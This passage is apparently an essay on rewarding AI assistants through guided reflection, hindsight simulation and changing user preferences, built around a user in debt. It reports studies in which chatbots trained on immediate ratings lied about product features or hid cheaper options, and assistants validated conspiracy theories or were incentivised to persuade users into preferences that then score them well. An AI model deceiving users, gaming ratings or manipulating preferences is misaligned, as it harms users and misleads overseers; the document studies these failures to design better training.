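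### People who defend answers they never gave

Asking people for reasons as well as preferences may not solve this problem. Experiments on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose, suggest that people often don't notice when something is wrong, even when they have to explain themselves.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a park a survey of moral opinions on a clipboard. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the board, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed. The experimenter asked the participant to read some answers aloud and explain them. 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed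 answers, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. People missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the extreme end of the scale.

These reversals can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), a tablet moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of the scale. One group only had to confirm the answers, while the other also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger in the group that had given reasons. The experiment had 140 participants, and a second one with 232 gave the same result.

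This is a problem for guided reflection, because asking people to explain themselves is usually what makes it reflective. Suppose a guide tells Ana, "So you'd rather have peace of mind than pay this off quickly. Why is that?" If she never said this, trying to explain it may give her that preference, even if the guide made an honest mistake. The system that Blair and colleagues built also guesses what a person cares about and asks for a response, so a language model that guesses wrong could have a similar effect.

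The effect has limits. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in how participants in Argentina intended to vote, although it reports that earlier experiments in Sweden had found one. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed that the answers had been altered. Strandberg and colleagues mention an experiment with pictures of faces in which the shift had disappeared after a week. All of these experiments relied on a trick. A guide that kept an accurate record of Ana's words would not mislead her in this way, though it could still influence her with arguments.

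### How well AI persuades

The best evidence about arguments comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared leading language models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

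Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved their partners' ratings by 4.7 points. The best performers from a persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

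The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. In a typical conversation, it made about 37 fact-checkable claims. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied.

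These systems were instructed to persuade people, and a well-designed guide would not be. But if Ana's assistant also guides her reflection, and its reward depends on what she endorses afterward, training could teach it to persuade without anyone telling it to. Ana might be harder to persuade than the participants were, because she knows more about her own debts than most people know about public policy. But she talks to her assistant most evenings, which might make her easier to persuade than participants who were talking to strangers.

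### Why her endorsement can't settle it

An AI can change Ana's mind without manipulating her. If it shows her that interest is adding $90 a month to her debts and she decides to act, it has given her a true reason. The fact matters to her choice, and she would probably reconsider if it turned out to be false. The AI exploits framing if it changes her verdict through wording, order or emphasis while the relevant facts stay the same. A false claim is neither a true reason nor framing, but she may experience it as a reason.

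The line is hard to draw in practice because, as Velleman points out, the same fact can move Ana differently in different forms. A guide could also give her thirty true reasons to leave the debts alone and only two to deal with them. A reasonable test is whether she would reach the same verdict if she heard the same facts put another way, heard the facts the guide left out, and learned how it had chosen what to say.

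Ana's later endorsement doesn't answer this question, because she has had only one of those conversations. Both kinds of influence end with her sincerely saying that she has thought it over and agrees. Suppose half of all sessions work by giving true reasons, after which 85% of people endorse the result, and the other half work by framing, after which 80% do. If Ana endorses the result, the probability that she had true reasons is

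0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.52,

barely more than the 0.5 we started with. The endorsement would be informative only if framing often left people dissatisfied, and a guide whose reward depends on endorsement would learn to avoid the kinds that do.

Reading her reasons may not help much either. Strandberg and colleagues note that researchers found no differences in meaning or emotion between people's explanations of real and altered choices. The lower confidence that Rieznik and colleagues measured is a more promising sign, so designers could ask Ana how sure she is. But Strandberg and colleagues also cite work in which people became more confident in their attitudes just by thinking about the subject for longer, so a guide could raise her confidence by keeping her talking.

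Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies by Thomas Costello and coauthors, one showing that an AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories and the other that it can talk people into them. Participants in either study could come away feeling better informed.

### Checks on the reflection

If designers can't tell from an endorsement how the AI obtained it, they have to control the conversation that comes before it. The most obvious precaution is to use a guide whose reward doesn't depend on Ana's conclusion. In the causal diagrams, no path should lead from what the guide says, through her conclusion, to that reward.

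A neutral guide can still influence Ana. Hall and colleagues told their participants that they had no moral or political agenda and would not judge anyone's opinions, and most people still accepted a reversed answer. Blair and colleagues' system had no stake in how anyone defined respect, yet it changed some people's definitions. Designers would also have to choose the guide's own reward carefully. If they train it on how much people like the sessions, it may learn to make reflection pleasant. Participants in the donation experiment found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the professional fundraisers, even though it was trying to get their money. The assistant's reward does depend on Ana's verdict, and it can influence her before she meets the guide. It would help to save her earlier answers where neither AI can alter them and show them to her verbatim before she decides.

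Varying the order of the questions can expose some kinds of framing. Suppose 200 people in Ana's position consider the same repayment plan. Half see the monthly payment first, and 70% of them endorse the plan. The other half see the total cost first, and 40% endorse it. Both groups have the same facts, so if the designers assigned people at random, the 30-point gap is mostly due to the order. A cautious designer could credit the assistant with only the lower figure. Nobody can hear both versions first, however, so the comparison needs many people and can't show whether the order swayed Ana herself. It also misses any influence that both versions share. If the assistant has told all 200 people that their creditors will probably give up, endorsement may fall in both groups and leave the gap unchanged.

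A second AI that argues the other side is a better defense against false and one-sided claims, because it could point them out. Designers would have to limit how much each side says. If persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims, a guide that makes 37 will tend to beat a critic that makes 12, whichever of them is right. Equal limits would remove that advantage, but they wouldn't ensure that the better case wins, because people in the experiments were poor at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk to one persuader at a time, so their results don't show how people judge when two capable AIs disagree. The critic would also have to be rewarded for finding real faults, because a critic rewarded for changing Ana's mind would just be a second persuader.

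The remaining option is to wait, though a week is probably too short, since the shifts that Strandberg and colleagues produced lasted that long. Persuasion had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. But a delay separates good influence from bad only if the bad kind fades faster. These figures are for whole conversations, with true and false claims together, so good reasons may fade just as quickly, and Ana might forget why she had decided to open the letters.

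In most cases, participants also had only one conversation about each proposal, and Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Suppose the effect fades by the same percentage each day, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over 300 days, and that nightly nudges simply add up. A nudge of only 0.1 points each evening would build up to almost 16 points, more than a single deliberately persuasive conversation achieved. Real persuasion probably fades fastest at first, which would make the total smaller. Even so, the delay would be of little use unless the assistant avoided the subject throughout, and Ana's debts would keep growing meanwhile.

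## Letting the later, better-informed self judge

Waiting lets persuasion fade, and it also lets Ana find out what happens. If her assistant says in March that her creditors will probably give up, and a court summons arrives in June, she no longer has to guess whether the advice was good. Designers could therefore base the reward on her later self's verdict. They wouldn't need a theory of ideal reflection, and they could ask the later Ana directly.

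But waiting a year to score each reply would be too slow for a developer, and real people would follow bad advice in the meantime. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by simulating the outcome.

### Rating the outcome as well as the conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train assistants on people's preferences, typically collects ratings as soon as a conversation ends. Someone rating advice then has to predict how it will turn out, and much of what she knows may come from the assistant. The assistant can therefore get a better rating by making her too optimistic. Liang and colleagues call the result a "positive illusion", in which the assistant exaggerates or invents good points and leaves out bad ones.

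Their method puts an outcome between the conversation and the rating:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant.
2. The user decides what to do, such as which television to buy.
3. A *world model*, which is a program that predicts what happens next, simulates the result of that decision.
4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the simulated result rates the assistant, and training uses this rating.

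To state the difference exactly, let s be Ana's real situation when the conversation ends, z her state of mind, and θ her preferences. Her utility is

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ),

where a_t is what she does at time t, r scores that moment by her preferences, and γ (between 0 and 1) gives later moments less weight. Write EU(s, z; θ) for the utility we should expect if her situation is s and she acts as someone in state of mind z would. Liang and colleagues then define two averages of EU:

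- The *foresight value* draws s from Ana's own beliefs about her situation.
- The *hindsight value* draws s from the world model's beliefs.

Suppose Ana would rate a year of ignoring the letters 8 if her creditors gave up and 3 if they didn't, and in fact they won't. An assistant that convinces her there is a 90% chance of their giving up raises the foresight value of ignoring the letters to

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5,

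which is more than the 7 she would give to solving the problem. The hindsight value stays at 3, provided the world model knows how creditors behave.

If the designers keep the world model's beliefs separate from Ana's, the assistant's words can change only hers. When the world model is a language model, they can do this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The assistant can then affect its reward through what Ana decides, as it should, but raising her hopes doesn't by itself increase that reward.

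Liang and colleagues add that this works even if the world model is the AI's own and contains mistakes. Those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort the model. They are right about distortion, but the assistant can still benefit from existing mistakes. If the world model itself gave Ana's creditors a 90% chance of giving up, the hindsight value of ignoring the letters would also be 7.5, and training would favor soothing Ana over solving her problem.

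### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a shopping chatbot. A customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see all the features. The customer must have one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wants to pay as little as possible for it. In training, the large language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings.

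They scored the customer's *true utility* by a simple rule:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a product that has it scores the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid.

For example, if two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one scores 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77.

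Training on immediate ratings made the chatbot dishonest. In one conversation, it recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product information did not specify the television's resolution. The simulated customer bought it. On a scale from −1 to 1, customers of one model trained this way gave an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, while their true utility averaged −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction averaged 0.41 and true utility averaged 0.18. Results were similar when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

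The world model didn't have to be large, since utility still reached 0.12 when the assistant's own much smaller model simulated the outcomes. But outcomes in a shop are easy to predict, because the simulation mostly has to show whether the product has the feature the customer asked for. Simulating Ana's year would mean predicting her creditors' actions, her income and her own behavior.

Liang and colleagues then tried two trained chatbots on 200 people, half assigned to each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot by choosing from a short list of actions, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item, which gave a measure of regret.

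| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer either. Yet the first one's customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing, which scores 0. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the second chatbot, presumably because customers who heard the truth could judge the service well at once.

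The honesty partly carried over to other tasks. A model trained on hindsight feedback only for shopping scored 0.50 on a group of tests for made-up facts, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

These are strong results for a method aimed at false expectations. The study made the later verdict unusually reliable, though, because the experimenters told each buyer the truth about the one feature that mattered. The scoring of true utility also depended mainly on that feature. Most buyers waited only minutes for hindsight, since the median participant finished the whole study in just under five minutes.

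### Advice that looks good because of what it left out

Hindsight training also taught one model a subtler way to mislead customers. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, A for $950 and B for $770, but the chatbot said that only A did. The customer bought A, which did have adjustable racks, so the outcome gave them no reason to complain.

Liang and colleagues report this as a failure of *partial hindsight*, in which the evaluator learns only part of the truth, here whether the chosen product was suitable. The purchase scored 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81 under their rule, so the customer did much better than someone who bought an unsuitable machine. Still, instead of lying about the product the customer would own, the chatbot now hid one the customer would never own. Liang and colleagues also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the evaluator sees everything, including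 the other products.

Real people rarely get oracle hindsight, which includes knowing how the options they didn't take would have turned out. Suppose Ana's assistant helps her into a repayment plan that costs $3,000 in interest and never mentions one that costs $2,000. A year later she may be delighted with the help because she still doesn't know about the cheaper plan. A simulation could show it to her, but the designers would have to decide which of the many things the assistant might have said to include in the comparison.

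### Real users who change their minds, and those who don't

Outside a simulation, people do revise their opinions of AI advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that prompted them to rate certain conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini soon after they happened. It prompted them again when they opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. The email is only a rough sign that something happened, since it doesn't show that the user followed the advice.

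The participants rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed for 23 and fell for 20. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five qualities, so one result this close to the usual limit of 0.05 could easily be chance. Also, most of the conversations were about homework, where people can often check an answer within a day or two.

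The participants' reasons are more informative than the averages. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy on ChatGPT's word, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another followed a recipe and found it confusing and the portion small. Both learned something they couldn't have known, or hadn't checked, when they first judged the answer, and a hindsight reward relies on this kind of correction.

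Some revisions had less to do with outcomes. One participant became warier of flattering answers because she was repeatedly asked to think about them in the surveys. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say they can't tell whether people's later judgments were more accurate or whether their expectations had changed. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, could also play a role. If Ana loses her job and misses her payments, she may blame a plan that was sensible when she made it. A simulation can reduce the effect of bad luck by running the same decision many times and averaging the ratings, which isn't possible in real life.

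In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret in ordinary use. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude without reading users' raw messages. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

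In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A preference model (a model that predicts which reply people would prefer, for use as a training reward) didn't correct for this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to invite disempowering replies and used a standard preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training should account for what happens to users in the longer term.

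In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. This isn't surprising, since the classifiers often looked for expressions of regret among those signs. Still, the low ratings suggest that a reward based on later ratings could discourage an assistant from writing such messages.

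In about 50 other cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false stories that Claude had validated. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, and conversations of this type got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Being left by a boyfriend would normally count as a bad outcome, but a woman who believes he was part of a plot may thank the assistant for exposing him.

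These users had lived through some of the consequences and still hadn't become better informed. In the shopping study, nobody could stay misled for long because the experimenters revealed the truth. Ana's case falls between the two, because a court summons would disprove the claim that her creditors will give up, but no letter can disprove the idea that money isn't worth worrying about.

Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they missed any regret that users felt later or told someone else about. They found no confirmed cases in which Claude had distorted a user's value judgments, but they warn against concluding that there were none. People may take years to recognize such a distortion, if they ever do.

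### Outcomes that take too long

A later self can judge only what has happened so far, so designers must choose how long to wait or how far to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping too soon. If a simulation covers N steps, the difference in utility that it finds between two courses of action is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest scores a single step can have. The error therefore shrinks toward zero as N grows, but it can shrink slowly. Take steps of one week, scores between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99, so that utility over an unlimited future can't exceed 100. Then the limit is 98 after one week, 59 after a year and 7 after five years. These are worst cases, but they show that a short look ahead guarantees almost nothing about a problem as slow as Ana's.

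Slow effects are also hard to detect in practice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 2,302 people in the UK, in which participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about matters such as their health. Of these, 75% reported following its advice, but this did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The advice may have been no use, or two weeks may have been too short for it to help. It may also have helped some people and hurt others, leaving no average effect. In any of these cases, a two-week well-being score would provide little useful signal for training.

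Longer delays also make it harder to tell what earned a rating. If Ana gives one rating at the end of a year, the designers have to work out which of several hundred conversations earned it. Even within a single chat, Zhu and colleagues point out, a reward for the final state of the conversation doesn't show which replies helped, so EIBench also scores each turn. *MICA* rewards the change each reply brings rather than how close the user is to full satisfaction, because otherwise a poor reply would get too much credit if the user was already doing well.

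Rewarding each change in the distance can still serve the overall goal, because the rewards add up to the total improvement. If the distance goes from 10 to 7 to 8 to 3, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. But this works only if something measurable changes after each reply. After an evening's conversation, Ana's debts are usually the same as they were that morning, and the main change is in her mood.

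Other designers have tried to train emotional-support models on the future effects of a reply. In *RLFF-ESC*, the method of Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs*, the system takes several candidate replies and simulates how the conversation would continue after each. A language model acting as a critic scores the conversation as it goes on. The simulation stops when the score passes a threshold, meaning that the user's emotional problem counts as resolved, or when the conversation reaches its maximum length. The reply's future-oriented reward is

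(c + 1/T) / 2,

where c is the critic's last score and T is the number of turns.

The 1/T term favors faster recovery. Suppose one reply leads to a score of 0.8 after two turns, and another leads to a full score of 1 after eight. The first gets (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65 and the second gets (1 + 0.125) / 2 ≈ 0.56, so a quick partial recovery ranks above a slower complete one. Yang and colleagues then use a threshold to convert each result to a yes-or-no label, and train a reward model to predict the label. With a threshold of 0.6, only the quick reply would count as a success.

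They report that the method beats earlier ones at reaching the conversation's goal and at producing good replies. But it only simulates the future up to the end of the conversation. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a similar reward, which adds up a simulated user's emotion scores over a fixed number of future turns, giving later turns less weight. A language model rates whether the user feels worse, the same or better, or whether the issue "has been solved". Looking a few turns ahead would penalize a joke that cheers Ana up for a moment and then annoys her, but not an evening of distraction that leaves the letters in the drawer, because she won't hear from a creditor until after the chat ends.

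These models cover a longer period than a reward for the next expression of mood, but they still estimate how the person feels. Hindsight simulation differs mainly in that the user leaves the conversation, acts, and learns the result.

### When the later self wants something else

Even with a long and accurate simulation, Liang and colleagues' definitions assume that a person's preferences θ stay the same as the person learns more. Their experiment guaranteed this by assigning participants their requirements and giving them only a few minutes with the chatbot. For example, a participant told to find an 8K television would not come to prefer 4K during the conversation.

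Ana's preferences can change over a year of evening conversations. Suppose the designers wait the full year, or simulate it perfectly, and reward the assistant with her own rating:

| What the assistant does | Current-state reward | Ana's rating after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Solve | 3 | 7 |
| Soothe | 8 | 3 |
| Persuade | 6 | 9 |

Judging in hindsight raises the reward for solving from 3 to 7 and lowers the reward for soothing from 8 to 3. The assistant can no longer do better by soothing Ana than by solving her problem, but persuading her now gets the highest reward, 9, even though an informed Ana whom the assistant hadn't influenced would rate it only 2.

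The persuaded Ana can know exactly what she owes, how much interest has built up and what is in the letters, and still sincerely give the year a 9. Showing her more of the outcome wouldn't lower the rating, and neither would a more accurate world model. When her rating rises, it could be because she has learned how things turned out or because she now cares about different things, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

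In principle, the definition of hindsight value can handle this. If θ stands for the preferences Ana had on Monday, then persuading her doesn't change θ, and her later contentment doesn't make the year a good one by that standard. But the designers get their evidence by asking the later Ana, who answers according to the preferences she has by then.

Persuasion has to last for this to pay. Say that it lasts the year with probability q, and that if it wears off, Ana looks at her debts and gives the year a 2. Then persuading beats solving on average when

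9q + 2(1 − q) > 7,

that is, when q is more than 5/7, or about 71%. One conversation would probably not be enough, given how much persuasion faded in the experiments with AI debaters. An assistant that talks to Ana most evenings can repeat itself, and training would reward it for doing so until the rating was in.

If the designers simulate Ana's later judgment instead of waiting for it, they could simulate how she would rate the year if she had never heard the assistant's arguments, just as they keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The persuaded Ana's 9 would then have no effect on the reward. But the simulated judge would no longer be Ana's later self, and she would lack any changes that the real Ana was right to welcome. If the assistant had helped Ana get over her dread of opening envelopes, the simulated Ana would still be afraid of them.

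## Whose preferences count when the AI can change them

The persuaded Ana's 9 and the uninfluenced Ana's 2 come from different preferences, so the designers have to decide which preferences to base the reward on.

### A model in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this choice mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts step by step and one fixed reward function scores every step. In their version, the Dynamic Reward MDP, the scoring can change because the person can. It has five parts:

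- S is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as how much Ana owes.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given their present states and the AI's action a.
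- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

The version of a person who scores a step can be earlier or later than the version who lives through it. For example, Ana as she is on Monday can score what happens in December, or the reverse.

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives each showing a score of −100 and each step of doing nothing a score of 10. Conspiracist Bob gives them +100 and −100. Natural Bob wouldn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracist Bob would want to see them even if he stopped being one. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to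 every cognitive state the person could reach.

To train the system anyway, a designer has to choose whose scores to add up over an interaction of H steps. Four of the options differ only in the θ they use, and each sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1:

- *Real-time reward*, Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), uses the person as he is at each step.
- *Initial reward*, Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), uses the person as he was at the start.
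- *Final reward*, Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), uses the person as he is at the end.
- *Privileged reward*, Σ R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), uses one cognitive state θ* that the designers consider correct.

If Bob starts in his natural state, three steps give these totals:

| Objective | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracies three times |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |
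| Final reward | 30 | 300 |
| Privileged reward, natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged reward, conspiracist Bob | −300 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the first push costs 100 and every later one earns 100. Influencing Bob throughout therefore beats leaving him alone when

−100 + 100(H − 1) > 10H,

which is true from three steps on. Under final reward, influence pays even in a single step, because the AI creates the Bob who will do the scoring.

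Initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one and to convert him again if he drifts back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, since a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same. Privileged reward works well if the designers choose natural Bob's preferences, but nothing in the formula requires that choice.

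Developers already make this choice when they pick a training method, usually without discussing it. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks with reinforcement learning resembles using real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles using final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions that Carroll and colleagues spell out. Rewarding Ana's assistant with her rating after a year is a clear case of final reward.

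A shorter horizon can help, since real-time reward wouldn't favor converting Bob if the system looked only two steps ahead. But clickbait is rewarded within a single step and then erodes the user's trust, so only a system that looks further ahead would learn to avoid it. A long horizon, like that of an assistant that talks to Ana most evenings, has its own danger. For a simple class of cases with two cognitive states and no way back to the original one, the paper proves that real-time reward always favors the change once the horizon is long enough. This holds if the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it.

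Most readers will side with natural Bob, since conspiracist Bob looks like a victim of manipulation. But the same numbers also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she wants it to nudge her, even when she is tired. Many people would side with the later Diana. No formula that uses only the numbers can favor the earlier person in one case and the later person in the other.

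### Being glad afterward

The motivation for final reward is sensible, because people often understand what they want better with time. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined the everyday version of this reasoning, "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it." It often works, as when a student who would rather go out tonight correctly predicts that she will be glad she studied.

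It can also fail when nobody has manipulated anyone. In one of Harman's cases, a teenage girl is considering whether to have a baby now. If she does, she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it, but it doesn't follow that she should have one now. Harman's explanation is that people reasonably become attached to the lives they have, even when better ones were open to them. Ana could likewise grow fond of what a year contained and be glad of it, even if the year went worse than it might have.

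Jon Elster describes a less reasonable kind of contentment in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and an unconscious process can relieve that feeling by weakening the desire. Elster calls the result an *adaptive preference*. He contrasts it with deliberately training oneself to want what is available, which he thinks a free person can do. He also says that adaptation tends to reverse when the options change, whereas what people learn from experience tends to last.

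That suggests a way to test the persuaded Ana. Suppose a creditor offers her a settlement she can afford. If she immediately starts to care about the debts again, she had probably stopped caring because they seemed hopeless. But the test can't show that a lasting change was good, and an assistant whose reward depended on the result would have a reason to make the change last.

Donald Bruckner replied to Elster in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). People adapt to their circumstances all the time, and it would be strange to call all the resulting preferences defective. For example, someone whose injury ends her dancing career may come to love teaching, and her being unable to perform doesn't make that love suspect. Bruckner thinks many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and he separates the good ones from the bad by whether the person would endorse them on reflection.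 This is a reasonable defense of the dance teacher, but it doesn't help much as a basis for a reward, because the persuaded Ana also endorses her preferences when she reflects on them.

### Holding the earlier preference fixed

If Ana's later verdict is unreliable, the designers could keep using the preferences she had on Monday. Derek Parfit gives a reason to doubt this approach in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that when he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and that this desire wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. Now he is older and no longer wants to be one. Few people would think that the old desire gives him a reason to start writing poems, however strong or long-lasting it was. Parfit uses the case to argue against theories that tell us both to fulfill our desires and to treat all times in our lives alike, since such theories would have to count past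 desires.

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit to show that a fixed preference also doesn't stop an AI from changing the person. In the example, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it.

Under initial reward, the assistant's best policy is to talk Derek into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step at −10. Privileged reward gives the same result if the designers treat his ambition as his correct preference. The assistant gets no reward for the change in Derek's feelings itself, but the outcome he wanted at the start requires that change. In similar examples, the person's own scores along the way can be arbitrarily low.

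This is why the paper defines an incentive for influence more broadly than Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive, which leaves out side effects. An objective gives this broader incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive states develop differently from how they would if the AI did nothing.

Derek's case isn't clearly a failure, though, because he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and an assistant that made him an unhappy poet did what he wanted. Whether it also wronged him depends on how far people can commit their later selves. Ana might face a mild version of this problem. Suppose that on Monday she wants to be free of debt in three years, whatever it takes, but after a year of strict budgeting she decides that seeing her friends matters more than finishing on time. An assistant rewarded for satisfying her Monday preferences would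 keep pressing her to stay home.

Philosophers have argued about such commitments in medicine, where people can use an advance directive to refuse treatment in case they later can't decide for themselves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems to enjoy her days. He asks us to suppose that before she became ill, she signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors let her die?

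Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow Margo's directive. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what would make one's life as a whole a success. He argues that Margo can no longer form judgments about her critical interests, so her earlier ones still stand. Rebecca Dresser objected in a 1995 reply that the doctors' patient is a woman who is enjoying her life now. She also argued that the earlier Margo couldn't know what dementia would be like for her, and that many people care less than Dworkin supposes about how their life looks as a whole.

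Neither position gives Monday's Ana lasting authority. Dworkin sides with the earlier Margo because the later one has lost the capacity to judge, not because the earlier one came first. The persuaded Ana can still reason about her life, so on Dworkin's view she could revoke any directive Monday's Ana had left. His argument would support Monday's Ana only if persuasion had damaged her later self's ability to judge.

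### Giving several selves a say

The designers could also count the preferences of more than one version of Ana. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone facing a decision that may change her values should take a weighted average of how her different selves value each option. For Ana, this requires each self's rating of all four options. Below, Monday's Ana has the same ratings as the informed, uninfluenced Ana. The persuaded Ana, whose other ratings are also invented, sees a year of dealing with creditors as a nuisance.

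| What the assistant does | Monday's Ana | Persuaded Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 |
| Solve | 8 | 5 |
| Soothe | 3 | 7 |
| Persuade | 2 | 9 |

If the persuaded Ana has weight w and Monday's Ana has the rest, persuading beats solving when w is more than 0.6. Weighting each self by how long she exists would reward the assistant for persuading Ana quickly. If it persuaded her within a month, the persuaded Ana would have eleven-twelfths of the weight for the year. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward, but they point out that it is unclear how to choose the weights in practice, and that choosing them afresh at every decision could produce inconsistent plans.

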